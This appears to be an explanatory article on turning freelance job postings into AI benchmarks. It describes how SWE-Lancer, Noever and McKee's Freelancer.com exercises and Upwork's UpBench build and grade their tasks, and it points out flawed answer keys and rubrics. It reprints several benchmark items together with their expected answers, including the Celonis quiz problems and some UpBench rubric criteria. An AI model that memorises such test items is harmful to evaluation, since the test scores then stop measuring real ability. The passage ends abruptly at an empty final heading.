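# Using freelance job postings as tasks for evaluating AI models

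## What a freelance job posting contains and why evaluators use it

Online freelance marketplaces, such as Upwork and Freelancer.com, are websites where people and firms hire independent workers for individual jobs, most of which can be done remotely on a computer. A client posts a description of a job, freelancers offer to do it at a price, and the client chooses one of them. Jobs range from designing a logo or translating a manual to spending months building a website.

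Since early 2025, several research groups have turned freelance jobs into benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases for comparing AI models. Many older benchmarks consist of exam questions or programming puzzles written for the test, and a high score on them is weak evidence that a model could do work a client would pay for. Freelance marketplaces hold millions of requests from people who wanted something done. However, the text a client posts can differ considerably from what the freelancer eventually agrees to do, and both can differ from the task a researcher later gives a model.

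### From posting to payment

Once a posting is live, freelancers reply with proposals. On Freelancer.com, a proposal is a bid with an amount, a number of days, a covering text and suggested milestones, each with its own payment. The client then contacts the bidders who look promising. *A Freelancer’s Guide to Freelancer.com* (2018), the company's handbook, tells bidders to use this conversation to clarify the scope and details, and to accept the job only when the terms are final. Upwork works in much the same way, with text messages and video calls before anyone signs. According to Upwork, most of its clients hire within three days of posting.

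The offer that follows is a new document. Upwork asks the client to update the title, description and payment terms when sending it, and the client can still switch between hourly and fixed pay. The freelancer may accept, decline or propose changes to the scope, price, dates and payment schedule, and can add attachments. The client responds to proposed changes with a revised offer or a refusal, and the two sides can repeat this exchange as many times as they need. The text they agree on is the brief, which is the description of the work that the freelancer receives.

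For a fixed-price job, which pays an agreed sum instead of an hourly rate, the client deposits the money before work begins. The freelancer then submits the deliverable, the file or files that make up the finished work. According to Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work*, the client has 14 days to approve it or ask for changes. A client who approves the work can pay the full sum, part of it or more. If the client does nothing in that time, Upwork releases the money automatically. A completed payment therefore shows only that the client approved the work or did not object in time.

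Hourly jobs have no comparable moment of acceptance, because Upwork bills the client every week for the hours logged. Partly for this reason, test builders have preferred fixed-price work. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built by Upwork's own researchers, leaves out hourly projects because their scope and the quality of their outcome are harder to determine. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (Noever and McKee, 2025) also uses only fixed-price postings, taken from Freelancer.com, because hourly rates would have needed separate handling.

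### The parts of a posting

Upwork's form for a new job has fields for a title, a category, skill tags, the size of the job, the level of expertise, a location, a budget and a description. Upwork allows up to ten skill tags and recommends three to five. Jobs are listed as small if they take a few weeks or less, medium if they take several months, and large if they are ongoing or take longer than a year. Expertise ranges from entry-level to expert. The client chooses hourly or fixed pay and enters a figure, which can be a rough estimate at this stage for a fixed-price job. Clients can also attach files and add screening questions for applicants.

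Noever and McKee used a public collection of about 9,000 similar postings from Freelancer.com, all in the site's data-analysis category. Each record has a title, a full description, skill tags, the client's location, a currency, a minimum and maximum price, and a label for fixed or hourly pay.

A client writes all this to attract bids, so the posting is as much an advertisement as a specification. Upwork tells clients they need not have every detail worked out, because freelancers can ask questions in their proposals and the client can discuss specifics in an interview. In one sample post from Upwork's 2026 guide for clients, a travel startup wants a designer for a pitch deck that will win over investors. The client sets a deadline, asks for an editable file, and attaches brand guidelines and links to decks it admires. The deck is supposed to contain market research and statistics, but the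 post includes no figures or outline of the slides. Much of the text is about the applicant, who should describe their process, show earlier decks and mention how much money their previous startup clients raised. In another sample post, for a web interface developer, applicants have to request the technical specifications.

Privacy rules further limit the detail in a posting. Upwork tells clients to leave out their company name, confidential documents, links that freelancers could use to contact them outside the platform, and any product name distinctive enough to identify the business, so a freelancer may learn who the client is and what the product is only after the public part of the hiring process.

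Much of the specification therefore comes after the posting, in private. Upwork's *Understanding milestones on fixed-price contracts* advises freelancers to agree with the client, before accepting an offer, on what they will deliver, how revisions will work and what success looks like. It also recommends using the site's message system for questions and revisions once work has begun. Outsiders cannot read those messages, although *Just DM Me (Politely)* (2021) used data about direct messages across more than 470,000 job applications to study how messaging affects hiring. Benchmark builders have not had the same material. Even at Upwork, Yi and colleagues withheld the old messages and original deliverables from the experts who prepared their test cases, for privacy reasons.

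Some postings are specific, however. Yi and colleagues describe the typical Upwork post as a short summary of the task with explicit constraints, such as the file format, the word count, the software to use, or the number of entries in a list. One client wanted reviews of dating sites with six advantages and three disadvantages each, all under 42 characters. Another would pay for a list of contacts only after the freelancer had replaced the invalid email addresses. Conditions like these are easy to check, and they are the easiest part of a posting to turn into a test. The description comes from a benchmark restricted to simple, well-defined jobs, so postings in general are probably less specific.

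### What a test needs and a posting lacks

An evaluation item is one test case for a model. It consists of instructions, any input files the work requires, and a way of grading the result. In one item from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the model must use a supplied spreadsheet of world happiness scores to build an interactive dashboard, with a map that shades each country by its score and a second chart linked to the map. It must deliver the dashboard as a self-contained package of web files. The item also includes a dashboard that a human professional made from the same brief. Graders compare the two and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version.

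A job posting supplies about half of what an evaluation task needs. It contains a request, sometimes files, and usually a price. Yi and colleagues found that images and PDFs were the most common attachments in their jobs, followed by Word documents and spreadsheets. Upwork also encourages clients to attach style guides and examples they like, which show the freelancer a direction but are not material to work on. The posting has no correct answer, because the work does not exist yet, and no rule for grading one. On the marketplace, the client looks at the finished work and decides whether to pay for it.

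Researchers cannot ask thousands of past clients to review new work, and automated grading has limits. Noever and McKee note that real postings tend to have open-ended requirements and that checking the results has historically required human judgment. A program can test whether a function returns the right number, but not whether a pitch deck would persuade an investor. Every benchmark built on freelance work therefore has to add an answer, a grading rule or both, and whoever adds them makes decisions that originally belonged to the client.

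### Upwork's categories of work

Upwork asks clients to choose a category for each job, and evaluators now usually use these categories to describe what a freelance benchmark covers. Mazeika and colleagues reproduce the list from late 2025, which has 12 categories and 64 subcategories.

| Category | Subcategories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software development | 12 | Web development, game design, QA testing |
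| Design and creative | 9 | Video and animation, logos, photography |
| Engineering and architecture | 9 | 3D modeling, civil engineering, interior design |
| Accounting and consulting | 6 | Bookkeeping, recruiting, coaching |
| IT and networking | 5 | Information security, database administration |
| Admin support | 4 | Data entry, virtual assistance |
| Data science and analytics | 4 | Machine learning, data extraction |
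| Legal | 4 | Contract law, immigration law |
| Writing | 4 | Editing, sales copy |
| Sales and marketing | 3 | Lead generation, digital marketing |
| Customer service | 2 | Technical support, community management |
| Translation | 2 | Localization, language tutoring |

Mazeika and colleagues tried the obvious alternative, O\*NET, a widely used database of occupations and work activities in the United States, and found it a poor fit. Its occupations describe the continuing duties of people in long-term posts, whereas a freelance job is a self-contained project with an end. Even its most specific activities, such as retrieving information from electronic sources, are so general that almost any desk job involves them. A benchmark could therefore cover many of them without covering much variety of work.

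An Upwork subcategory can hold quite different trades. Audio and music production, for example, includes both composing and sound editing. The number of subcategories under a heading also doesn't indicate how many jobs clients post there. Software has twelve and translation has two because Upwork divided them that way. Mazeika and colleagues shorten "subcategory" to "category" through most of their paper, so the 23 categories they report are 23 of Upwork's 64 subcategories, and they belong to nine of its twelve main headings.

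### Why evaluators use freelance jobs

Evaluators use freelance job postings mainly because they reflect real demand. A client with money at stake wanted the dating-site reviews or the dashboard, so researchers didn't have to guess which tasks matter in the economy. This argument is weaker for jobs that were only posted, because posting on Upwork is free and shows only that someone considered hiring. Yi and colleagues instead use jobs that freelancers completed and clients paid for, which is considerably better evidence that someone valued the work.

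Job postings also list prices, so a researcher can add up the prices of the tasks a model completes and report its score in dollars, which readers unfamiliar with benchmark percentages can understand. But the price may be the client's initial estimate, the amount in the contract or the amount the client finally paid, and these can differ.

Freelance job postings also cover a wider range of work than a coding benchmark, which tests one profession. Clients on a single marketplace hire structural engineers, bookkeepers, illustrators and Sinhalese transcribers, and their jobs require many file types besides text and code.

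Clients also keep posting new jobs. Rabinovich (2025), in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost*, reports more than 3 million postings a year from roughly 800,000 active clients. Rabinovich is Upwork's chief technology officer and a co-author of *UpBench*, which the company intends to refresh with new jobs over time. Benchmarks need new jobs because the mix of work that clients want changes, and because test cases that have been public for a while may be in a model's training data. Many postings are visible from the start even to people without an Upwork account, so recent ones are more useful than old ones.

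However, the supply of postings depends partly on the AI abilities that the tests measure. Upwork (2026), in its second-quarter results, reported 763,000 active clients, and chief executive Hayden Brown said that lower-complexity work "continues to shift toward automation". In remarks on the third quarter, Upwork (2026) described a continuing move toward more complex work and larger clients. Short, simple, well-specified jobs make the most convenient evaluation items. If clients now give those jobs to AI instead of posting them, a benchmark that regularly draws new tasks from the marketplace will tend to get harder each year, and models could improve while their scores stay flat.

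### Four ways to build the test

The early reference point for this work is SWE-Lancer, which Samuel Miserendino and colleagues released in February 2025. Noever and McKee describe it as a set of over 1,400 real software tasks from Upwork, worth $1 million in total and ranging from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. The best model at the time solved about 26% of the coding tasks. (Noever and McKee credit the benchmark to Chen and colleagues, 2023, which is a slip; Yi and colleagues give the right attribution.)

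Later projects have built tasks from freelance work in four ways. Noever and McKee rewrite each posting as a programming exercise that a computer can mark, so the model works on a task that no client ordered. *UpBench*, by Yi and colleagues, keeps the client's text and attachments and has experienced freelancers add a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader marks pass or fail. Mazeika and colleagues buy finished projects from the freelancers who did them, including the brief, input files and deliverable. Other benchmark builders borrow only the marketplace's categories and write new tasks to fill them. Of these designs, only *UpBench* gives the model the posting that the client published. The freelancers who originally did those jobs could also ask the client what the posting meant.

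## Freelancer.com postings rewritten as automatically marked exercises

Rewriting postings is probably the least laborious way to turn freelance work into a test, but the resulting exercises can differ greatly from what the clients wanted. Noever and McKee borrowed the idea of scoring models on freelance jobs from SWE-Lancer, for which OpenAI had experienced software engineers verify the tests for coding jobs three times. To avoid this labor, they turned postings into synthetic tasks, which are exercises newly written from a posting. A computer can mark thousands of answers to such exercises, and anyone can repeat the test on a newer model. But a person or program has to invent each exercise, and the score depends heavily on what they invent.

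### From 9,193 postings to 1,115 tasks

Oresanya and colleagues published the 9,193 data-analysis postings in 2022 on Kaggle, a website for sharing data and running machine-learning contests. After setting aside the hourly jobs, Noever and McKee converted the budgets to US dollars and dropped postings without clear price information. They don't report how many postings each step removed. The benchmark has 1,115 tasks, about one for every eight postings in the dataset.

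Each remaining posting then had to become a problem that a model could solve in one session. Noever and McKee automated part of this with rules of thumb based on the job's title and tags. In their example, a job called "Data Entry - 2", tagged "excel" and "data processing", might become an instruction to write a Python script that reads an Excel file and performs "XYZ data processing", with a sample file and the expected output. "XYZ" is their placeholder for the client's actual request, which the title and tags don't reveal. The client may not have wanted a script at all, since people who post data-entry jobs often just need someone to type.

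When a description does ask for something specific, Noever and McKee reduce it to a smaller task. One client wanted a federated learning algorithm inside a Flutter app. Federated learning trains a model across many people's devices without gathering their data in one place, and Flutter is a toolkit for building apps, so this could be a substantial engineering project. The rewritten task keeps only a core component, such as one algorithm or one data transformation. They print a shortened record for this job and say its tests check "perhaps the algorithm's output on certain input data", an oddly vague description of their own example.

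Each task has a single objective and includes all the information needed to meet it. Programming tasks specify the function to write and give example inputs, and the marking program contains the correct outputs for about four test cases. Data-analysis tasks might supply a small dataset and ask for one result, such as a summary statistic. The tasks cover data cleaning, web scraping, statistics, simple machine learning and scripts that connect to other software. Noever and McKee compare their difficulty to easy and medium problems on LeetCode, a site where programmers practice for job interviews. Each task also has an estimated price.

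Noever and McKee see the lack of ambiguity as an advantage, because the score then depends on solving the problem rather than on gathering missing context, which freelancers routinely have to do.

### One prompt, one answer

Noever and McKee tested four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and Mistral 7B, a small open-weights model. Haiku and GPT-4o-mini were their makers' smaller, cheaper models even when the paper appeared in May 2025, though the paper calls all four state of the art. All four are long out of date, so the scores are more useful as evidence about the test than about AI.

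Each model received the task description, any input data and format instructions, and had one attempt at each task. It saw no worked examples and had no tools or internet access, so it couldn't run its code before answering. For programming tasks, the marking program ran the code in an isolated environment with a time limit and compared the outputs with the expected ones. An answer that wasn't runnable code failed. For other tasks, the program compared the model's text with the expected answer, allowing minor differences in formatting. Noever and McKee checked a sample of the pass-or-fail decisions by hand.

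A model solved a task only if it passed every test case.

| Model | Tasks solved | Test cases passed | Tasks with one failed test | Tasks with all tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 877 (78.7%) | 94% | 210 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 862 (77.3%) | 93% | 212 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 764 (68.5%) | 90% | 271 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 474 (42.5%) | 79% | 419 | 6 |

Most of the unsolved tasks were near misses. Haiku failed only one test in 210 of the 238 tasks it didn't solve, and Mistral did so in 419 of its 641. Because a task counts as solved only if every test passes, a gap of 14 percentage points between the two models in test cases passed becomes a gap of 36 points in tasks solved. Noever and McKee take the near misses as a sign that a little debugging could bring the best models close to 100%. They attribute most of the best models' errors to wrongly formatted answers and to code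 that worked on small inputs but ran too slowly on a large one. Qwen made more errors of logic, such as counting from the wrong position in a list. Mistral often got one part of a multi-step problem right and missed another.

Haiku's 78.7% is about three times the best model's 26% in SWE-Lancer. Noever and McKee attribute the difference partly to Claude's training and partly to clearer, simpler tasks. The tasks must account for nearly all of it, because the SWE-Lancer leader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger and stronger model from the same family as Haiku.

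### A permanent job turned into a quiz

Noever and McKee print one task at length in an appendix. In the posting, one of the Big Four consulting firms seeks a "Celonis Subject Matter Expert" to help companies short of cash improve their working capital, roughly the money they have available for day-to-day operations. Celonis sells software for process mining, which uses time-stamped records in a company's computer systems to reconstruct how its work actually proceeds, for example how an invoice gets paid after it arrives.

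The person hired would design and build analytics tools for this purpose, understand how data is organized in SAP business software, and explain technical problems to non-technical people. The posting also asks for a strong technical education, experience with SQL and programming languages, and confident English. It offers a permanent contract. Applicants have a screening call, an interview with the hiring manager and a technical interview before any offer.

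The posting advertises for an employee, so no freelancer could complete it and send in a file. It seems to have passed the fixed-price filter because its record lists a fixed budget of €20,000 to €50,000, which looks more like a salary. Noever and McKee acknowledge that automatic marking forced them to exclude work such as consulting, yet their main example is a job at a consulting firm.

The posting becomes a 60-minute quiz with four multiple-choice questions and four "string transformation" problems, in which the candidate turns a piece of text into another piece of text according to a rule. The multiple-choice questions are worth 10 points each, the string problems 15, and the pass mark is 70. These are the string problems:

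| Text supplied | What to work out | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three purchase orders, each with a status and a date | The number of orders, different dates and approvals | 3, 2, 1 |
| Four processes and their durations | The processes that took more than 200 milliseconds | Process B, Process D |
| One user's login, logout and second login | The minutes between each event and the next | 75, 15 |
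| One business case with four time-stamped activities | The minutes up to each activity after the start | Review 90, approve 165, end 45 |

All four expected answers are correct. However, the record has no separate field for instructions, and the rule for each problem appears only in an "explanation" beside the answer. Without its explanation, the purchase-order problem would be three purchase orders with no instructions, but the explanation includes the answer, "3 total POs, 2 unique dates, 1 approved status". The explanation for the 200-millisecond problem also gives away the answer, while those for the other two state only the rule. Noever and McKee don't say which fields they showed to the models.

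The appendix includes only three of the four multiple-choice questions, and two of those have doubtful answer keys. One asks which SQL function to use in Celonis to calculate the median duration between two events. The key marks MEDIAN wrong, on the grounds that it is not a standard SQL function, and accepts a longer expression using PERCENTILE_CONT. But *MEDIAN*, a page in Celonis' documentation for versions 4.0 to 4.6, describes a built-in MEDIAN function that does this calculation. Celonis analyses use the company's own query language, PQL, which the company describes as fundamentally different from SQL despite the familiar syntax. A specialist who uses Celonis daily could easily choose MEDIAN and lose the points.

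Another question is how to compute a running total that restarts each month in Tableau, a program for charts and dashboards. The keyed answer is WINDOW_SUM with "MONTH" as its fourth argument, but Tableau's *Table Calculation Functions* lists no such argument for WINDOW_SUM. The answer's other arguments would add up the values from the current row to the last one, while a running total adds them from the first row to the current one. RUNNING_SUM, which is marked wrong in the key, does this within each group, so it restarts each month if the user groups the data by month. The key is right for the remaining question, which is about removing incomplete rows in pandas, a Python library for handling data.

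The quiz takes mostly vocabulary from the posting. It mentions Celonis, Python, SQL and Tableau, and its purchase orders and process times belong to the same general subject. The client also tagged SAP and Power BI, but neither appears in the printed questions. The record contains a second list of "skill tags", including Excel and the statistics program SPSS, but none of them match the tags on the posting. The quiz doesn't involve diagnosing a company's cash problems, connecting to its data, or persuading its managers.

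At most, the quiz resembles a technical interview for the posted job. Employers use tests like this because people who know a program's functions have usually used the program. A language model can learn the function names from manuals and online forums, so the same answers are much weaker evidence that it could do the job.

### Whether the other tasks look like this

The main text of the paper describes models writing code that a program then runs, rather than answering quiz questions. The paper's results contain some evidence about which format is typical. If each task were one program with four test inputs, failures should often come together, because a program that crashes fails all four tests. If the tests were four separate short questions, a mistake on one would have little effect on the others, so the chance of passing all four would be roughly the chance of passing one raised to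 the fourth power.

For Haiku, this gives 0.936⁴, or about 77%, and it solved 78.7% of the tasks. For Mistral, it gives 40%, and the model solved 42.5%. If the questions were separate, Mistral would also be expected to fail everything in about two tasks, but it did so in six. Six is still remarkably few for a small model writing programs, especially when any answer that doesn't run counts as a failure.

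The pattern fits a benchmark made largely of separate questions, like the Celonis quiz. It can't settle the matter, because Noever and McKee also report code that timed out on large inputs, and a multiple-choice answer can't time out. Their totals come to exactly four tests per task, while the quiz has eight items, so it's unclear how they scored it. (The published breakdown of Haiku's errors adds up to 269 failed tests, but the text reports 287. The figures for the other three models agree.)

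Noever had used the quiz format before. In *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* (2023), Noever and Ciolino gave OpenAI's models 1,149 multiple-choice exams for professional qualifications and counted more than 70% correct as a pass. GPT-3 passed 39% of them. The newer GPT-3.5 passed exams in wine and beer tasting, though they acknowledge that it relied on acquired knowledge, not direct experience. The freelance tasks are in an online repository called "certify", which suggests that the Celonis quiz developed from the earlier project.

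### Who checks the questions

Noever and McKee make a reasonable practical case for rewriting. It removes the cost of human graders, gives every model the same conditions, and makes the test easy to repeat. They also argue that any improvement in a model will translate directly into a higher score, which holds only if the questions and answer keys are sound. They don't mention an expert review of the keys, and their manual check covered only whether the program had marked answers correctly, so it could have missed errors in the keys themselves.

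In *Self-building benchmarks* (2025), del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler asked language models to turn O\*NET's descriptions of what workers do into practical exams. The models first judged whether each task could work as a remote exam and what materials and tools it would require. They then wrote the instructions, invented the materials, and produced an answer key and a marking program. Only 149 tasks, about 7%, could become exams using text and data alone. In computing and mathematics, the share was below 4%. Noever and McKee describe no comparable screening, and a permanent consulting job would probably not have passed one.

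The finished exams then had to pass several checks. Each exam's marking program had to give full marks to its answer key, and another call to the model checked that the exam made sense. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's exams passed 83% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 78% and OpenAI's o3's only 16%. One rejected exam was supposed to test whether a programmer could correct errors, but candidates had to report whether their own work had passed. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler admit that similar mistakes may remain in exams that passed. Their checks are also better at catching contradictions than false statements, so the answer key to the Tableau question could earn full marks even if it were wrong about Tableau.

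*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent pipeline with much stricter controls. Machine-written professional tasks first had to pass eight automatic checks and nine criteria judged by a model. Because the same family of models had both written and judged the tasks, the developers then had a model from another family vote on five kinds of defect. Only about 42% of the tasks passed this second filter. This suggests that one round of automatic approval is not enough, although filters differ in strictness, so it doesn't mean that more than half of Noever and McKee's tasks are defective.

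How an exam is written also strongly affects how hard it is. On del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler's exams, the median score was 34.5 out of 100 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and zero for GPT-4o, although smaller versions of both models solved more than three quarters of the Freelancer.com tasks. Much of the shortfall came from formatting errors, which affected 43% of Sonnet's submissions and 49% of GPT-4o's. The content was also hard. Models did worst on data manipulation and financial calculation, and the average score on a task about computing revenue and expenses was 12.9%. The Freelancer.com tasks also mainly involve this kind of data handling, so a model's score on "data work" is hard to interpret without looking at the exercises.

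Invented exercises can be large and use real material. The purchase orders in the Celonis quiz fit on a single line, whereas *JobBench* (2026), which starts from occupations and not job postings, supplies 502 reference files for its 130 tasks. Most of these files are public records from sources such as government agencies and research repositories.

### What a high score supports

A high score on the Freelancer.com tasks shows that a model can answer short, explicit questions about data and code on the first attempt. Scores also separate strong models from weak ones, the use that Noever and McKee defend most convincingly. GPT-4o-mini's 35-point lead over Mistral surely reflects a real difference. But Haiku leads GPT-4o-mini by 15 tasks out of 1,115, a gap that chance or a few bad answer keys could easily produce.

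Noever and McKee expect their results to overstate how well an AI freelancer would do, because real requirements can be vague and clients change their minds. They describe the scores as "an upper bound on what the models could achieve" when everything about a task is explicit and straightforward. But they also suggest that Haiku is approaching human-level proficiency on well-specified coding tasks. They base the human level on their own estimate that a competent engineer would solve at least 95% of the tasks, and they report no test of human engineers.

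"Upper bound" is also not quite the right description of the scores. They may be too low, since the models had a single attempt and couldn't run their code, and Noever and McKee expect that a chance to test and correct it would help. More importantly, a test gives an upper bound on performance in a job only if it is an easier version of that job, so that anyone who fails the test would fail the job too. The federated learning exercise might qualify, because a model that can't write the algorithm can't build the app around it. The Celonis quiz doesn't qualify, because an experienced consultant could miss both doubtful questions and still do excellent work. A model with full marks might also be unable to connect to a client's SAP system.

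Even tests far more realistic than the Freelancer.com exercises support only limited conclusions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Brand and Burnham of the research group Epoch AI reviewed three benchmarks with tasks that take people between two and 29 hours on average. They conclude that high scores would suggest that AI models can usefully assist with separate tasks, not that they can automate whole professions, because the tasks are self-contained and leave out the usual exchanges about goals and feedback. The Freelancer.com exercises also leave out these exchanges and are much shorter.

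Other researchers don't seem to have used the benchmark much. As of March 2026, the page for Noever and McKee's paper on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed no linked models, datasets or demonstrations. This is weak evidence, because people can use the benchmark without linking to the paper. The task file has been public since 2025, and the printed example includes its answers. If the other records do too, newer models may have seen both the questions and the answers during training.

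## UpBench: Upwork postings kept as written and graded by rubric

Unlike the Freelancer.com exercises, *UpBench* keeps the client's original wording and uses human graders. Yi and colleagues at Upwork released the benchmark, which contains 322 jobs, in November 2025 and revised it that December. An agent, meaning a model that works through a job in steps with a few tools, receives the posting and its attachments and produces a deliverable. A freelancer then checks the deliverable against that job's rubric.

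Upwork publishes the UpBench results as its Human+Agent Productivity Index. The headline figure is a gain of up to 70% in completed jobs when a human expert reviews the agent's work. Most of the problems with the benchmark concern this figure.

### How a job gets into the benchmark

Yi and colleagues started with completed fixed-price jobs that had a single milestone, so each job had one delivery and one payment. Upwork says on the index's public page that it also dropped jobs whose price changed. These filters are sensible for a test built from postings, because an extra milestone or a new price often means that the client and freelancer changed the work after the job was posted. The experts who prepared the test couldn't see the messages about those changes. A job with one milestone and an unchanged price is more likely to match its posting, though a client can still explain a great deal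 in a message without changing the price.

Freelancers hired through Upwork then read each posting. The paper thanks eight of them by name. All had perfect satisfaction scores, and together they had earned over $1 million in 96,000 hours. If the total was close to $1 million, they averaged a little over $10 an hour. One group took software, engineering and data science, and the other took accounting, admin support, marketing, translation and writing. This is a loose version of the matching Yi and colleagues describe, in which freelancers were matched to the field of each job. The jobs include work in German, Italian and Sinhalese, and it seems unlikely that so few people could read all three.

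The expert first decides whether a posting is context-complete, meaning its text and attachments contain everything needed to do the work without substantial follow-up questions. The instructions list common gaps, such as broken links and missing product names. The expert also looks for personal data, including anything that reveals the client's company. A second expert confirms the jobs that qualify.

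The completeness check makes grading fairer, but it removes one of the main difficulties of freelance work. UpBench drops postings with serious gaps, so an agent gets no credit for noticing missing information. Yi and colleagues report only the final 322 jobs. The number of postings the experts rejected would have been useful for measuring how often a posting contains enough information to do the job.

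*Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, a 2025 paper by Terzolo, Yi and colleagues for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, describes an earlier version of the pipeline that left part of this judgment to a program. Simple rules selected fixed-price, single-milestone jobs, and an automated "Qualification Agent" judged whether each was feasible. The jobs that passed formed the Qualified set. People then validated a subset by hand, the Verified set, and made sure it contained no personal data so that other researchers could use it. The jobs span nine categories and 572 types of task, with average payouts from $35 to $250, but the abstract doesn't give the number of jobs in either set. The first results covered only writing.

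If a model decides which jobs are feasible, the test will favor jobs that look easy to a model. UpBench has less of this risk because people make the decision.

### From a client's request to a criterion

Once a job qualifies, an expert writes five to 20 criteria for it. A grader should be able to verify each one in a minute or two, based on facts rather than taste. Yi and colleagues' examples of good criteria include a report that analyzes all 12 months of a dataset, a report that gives five strategic recommendations with reasons, and a text of 90 to 120 words. Their bad examples include work "of professional quality", which is subjective, and an analysis that is "thorough and insightful", which nobody can measure. The expert must also ignore deadlines and requirements about the worker, such as living in the United States.

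Each criterion is labeled critical, important, optional or pitfall. A deliverable must meet every critical criterion to be acceptable, and it should also meet the important ones. Optional criteria cover desirable extras. Pitfalls are faults to avoid, such as factual errors or content outside the scope of the job.

A rubric limited to what a grader can check quickly can miss poor quality. Anyone can confirm that a report has five recommendations, but the client presumably also wanted them to be good. Rabinovich acknowledges that the index doesn't measure tone or style, and that a job counted as complete may be worse than the work a professional delivered.

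Upwork's page shows five of the jobs with their rubrics, so readers can compare what the clients wrote with the criteria the experts drew from it.

| Job | Client's request | Criterion in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| List of sales contacts | Two to four contacts at each US-based app company | Two to four contacts, or a note if a reasonable search finds fewer (critical) |
| Directory of banks | The "top banks" in each state, and also "all banks" | All banks on the website (critical) |
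| Italian landing page | A translation of 1,500 words, or about 1,600 | 1,675 words (important) |
| Medical blog post | 500 words and three keywords | 621 words (critical) |
| Booking app | About five simple screens, needed immediately | Five screens (critical); turnaround that suits the urgency (important) |

The bank directory is a good example of the method working. The client described the list in two conflicting ways, and the expert chose one. The client also asked applicants to type "Banks" at the top of their proposals to prove they had read the post, and the expert sensibly left this out.

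The contact list's rubric is less reassuring because it requires a summary tab and a frozen header row, neither of which is in the posting. Both belong to important criteria, so an agent could find every contact correctly and still fail the job because it didn't freeze the header row.

In the translation job, the client expected fluent, native Italian. The seven criteria cover the hyperlinks, the file format, the word count and the order of the contents, but none covers the accuracy or fluency of the Italian, so a bad translation could pass.

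The blog post is the strangest of the five. The client promised to supply the topic and keywords later, so the posting was incomplete. But the rubric requires an exact title about the causes of obesity and three mentions of a particular doctor. One criterion says the post "contains 621 words", as if the expert were describing a finished article. That article may have been a sample among the client's attachments, since the experts weren't supposed to see earlier deliverables. However, Yi and colleagues write that rubrics draw on "deliverable context", and their database has a field that covers deliverable quality. Either way, nobody could have guessed the title from the posting's text. The personal-data check should also have removed the doctor's name.

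The booking app's rubric breaks the rules for writing criteria. One criterion concerns turnaround time, which the experts were supposed to ignore, and another requires the design to follow common usability standards, which depends heavily on the grader's taste. Five jobs are too few to judge the other 317, but Upwork chose these five to display.

The full set of rubrics also strongly emphasizes form. Yi and colleagues used a language model to sort all the criteria into 20 groups with similar meanings. The largest group, with 18% of the criteria, covers the format and contents of the deliverable, and the second, with almost 8%, covers the rows and columns of spreadsheets. Criteria about the structure and data of financial reports made up 3.4% of the total but 7.5% of the failures. The smaller percentages mean little, because some groups, such as one about maps of UK areas, are so specific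 that they probably come from a single job.

### Scores on the first attempt

In the paper, the completion rate is the share of jobs in which every critical and important criterion passes. Upwork's public page describes a stricter rule, requiring every criterion to pass. Taken literally, the paper's definition could allow a booking app full of unlicensed images to count as complete, because the job's copyright criterion is classed as a pitfall rather than as critical or important.

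Under either rule, long rubrics are harder to satisfy than short ones. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of passing each criterion, independently of the others. It would complete 77% of jobs with five required criteria but only 36% of those with 20. An expert who writes a more thorough rubric therefore lowers the score for the same work. Yi and colleagues also report a rubric score, the average share of criteria passed, which gives partial credit for near misses.

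They tested three models in the same basic setup. The numbers of jobs below follow from their published percentages.

| Agent | Complete on first attempt | Complete after human feedback | Jobs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 128 (39.8%) | 165 (51.2%) | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 (19.9%) | 104 (32.3%) | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 63 (19.6%) | 108 (33.5%) | 45 |

Gemini and GPT-5 differed by one job on the first attempt. Claude's lead is much too large to be explained by chance in which jobs were chosen, which would move its score by about five percentage points either way. The lead is still surprising because GPT-5 was newer and did better on most public tests at the time. The shared setup may have suited Claude.

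The five-point margin also doesn't account for disagreement between graders, which Yi and colleagues didn't measure. They acknowledge this and recommend using several independent graders. Disagreement is especially damaging when work must meet every required criterion to pass, because one disputed criterion can decide the whole job. Graders could also skip a criterion if it was irrelevant or they lacked the skills to judge it, and Yi and colleagues don't explain how a skipped criterion affects the result.

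More seriously, Yi and colleagues report no rubric scores for the freelancers who originally did the jobs. Those freelancers were all paid because the client either accepted the work or didn't object in time. But a contact list that satisfied the client may well have lacked a summary tab. Without scores for the original work, we can't tell whether 39.8% is far below the human level or partly a result of fussy rubrics.

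### Whether the agents saw the rubric

The agents in UpBench appear to have been given the grading rubric along with the posting, though the paper is inconsistent about this. In its step-by-step algorithm, the agent produces its first submission from the job and the rubric. The agents are also described as producing a deliverable "aligned with the specified rubric". However, the same description lists their inputs as the posting, the attachments and any earlier submissions, without mentioning the rubric.

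If the agents saw the rubrics, UpBench measures whether they can follow a checklist with the posting as background, although its use of original postings suggests that it tests how they handle vague requests. The rubric settles the questions that a vague posting leaves open. An agent with the bank rubric doesn't need to decide whether the client wants the top banks or all of them, and an agent with the blog rubric can copy the title from it. The low scores would also look worse for the models, because they failed to do things they had been told to do.

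If the agents didn't see the rubric, the scores are unfairly low instead. Some jobs, including the blog post, would have been practically impossible unless the client's attachments supplied the missing details. On other jobs, agents would have failed for leaving out features the expert had added.

Whether the agents saw the rubric also affects how to interpret their improvement after human feedback. Feedback to an agent that already had the rubric would only point out its mistakes, but an agent without it would also learn what the grader was looking for, and much of its improvement would come from finally receiving the full instructions. Yi and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the prompts or by running the agents both with and without the rubric.

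### What the human feedback added

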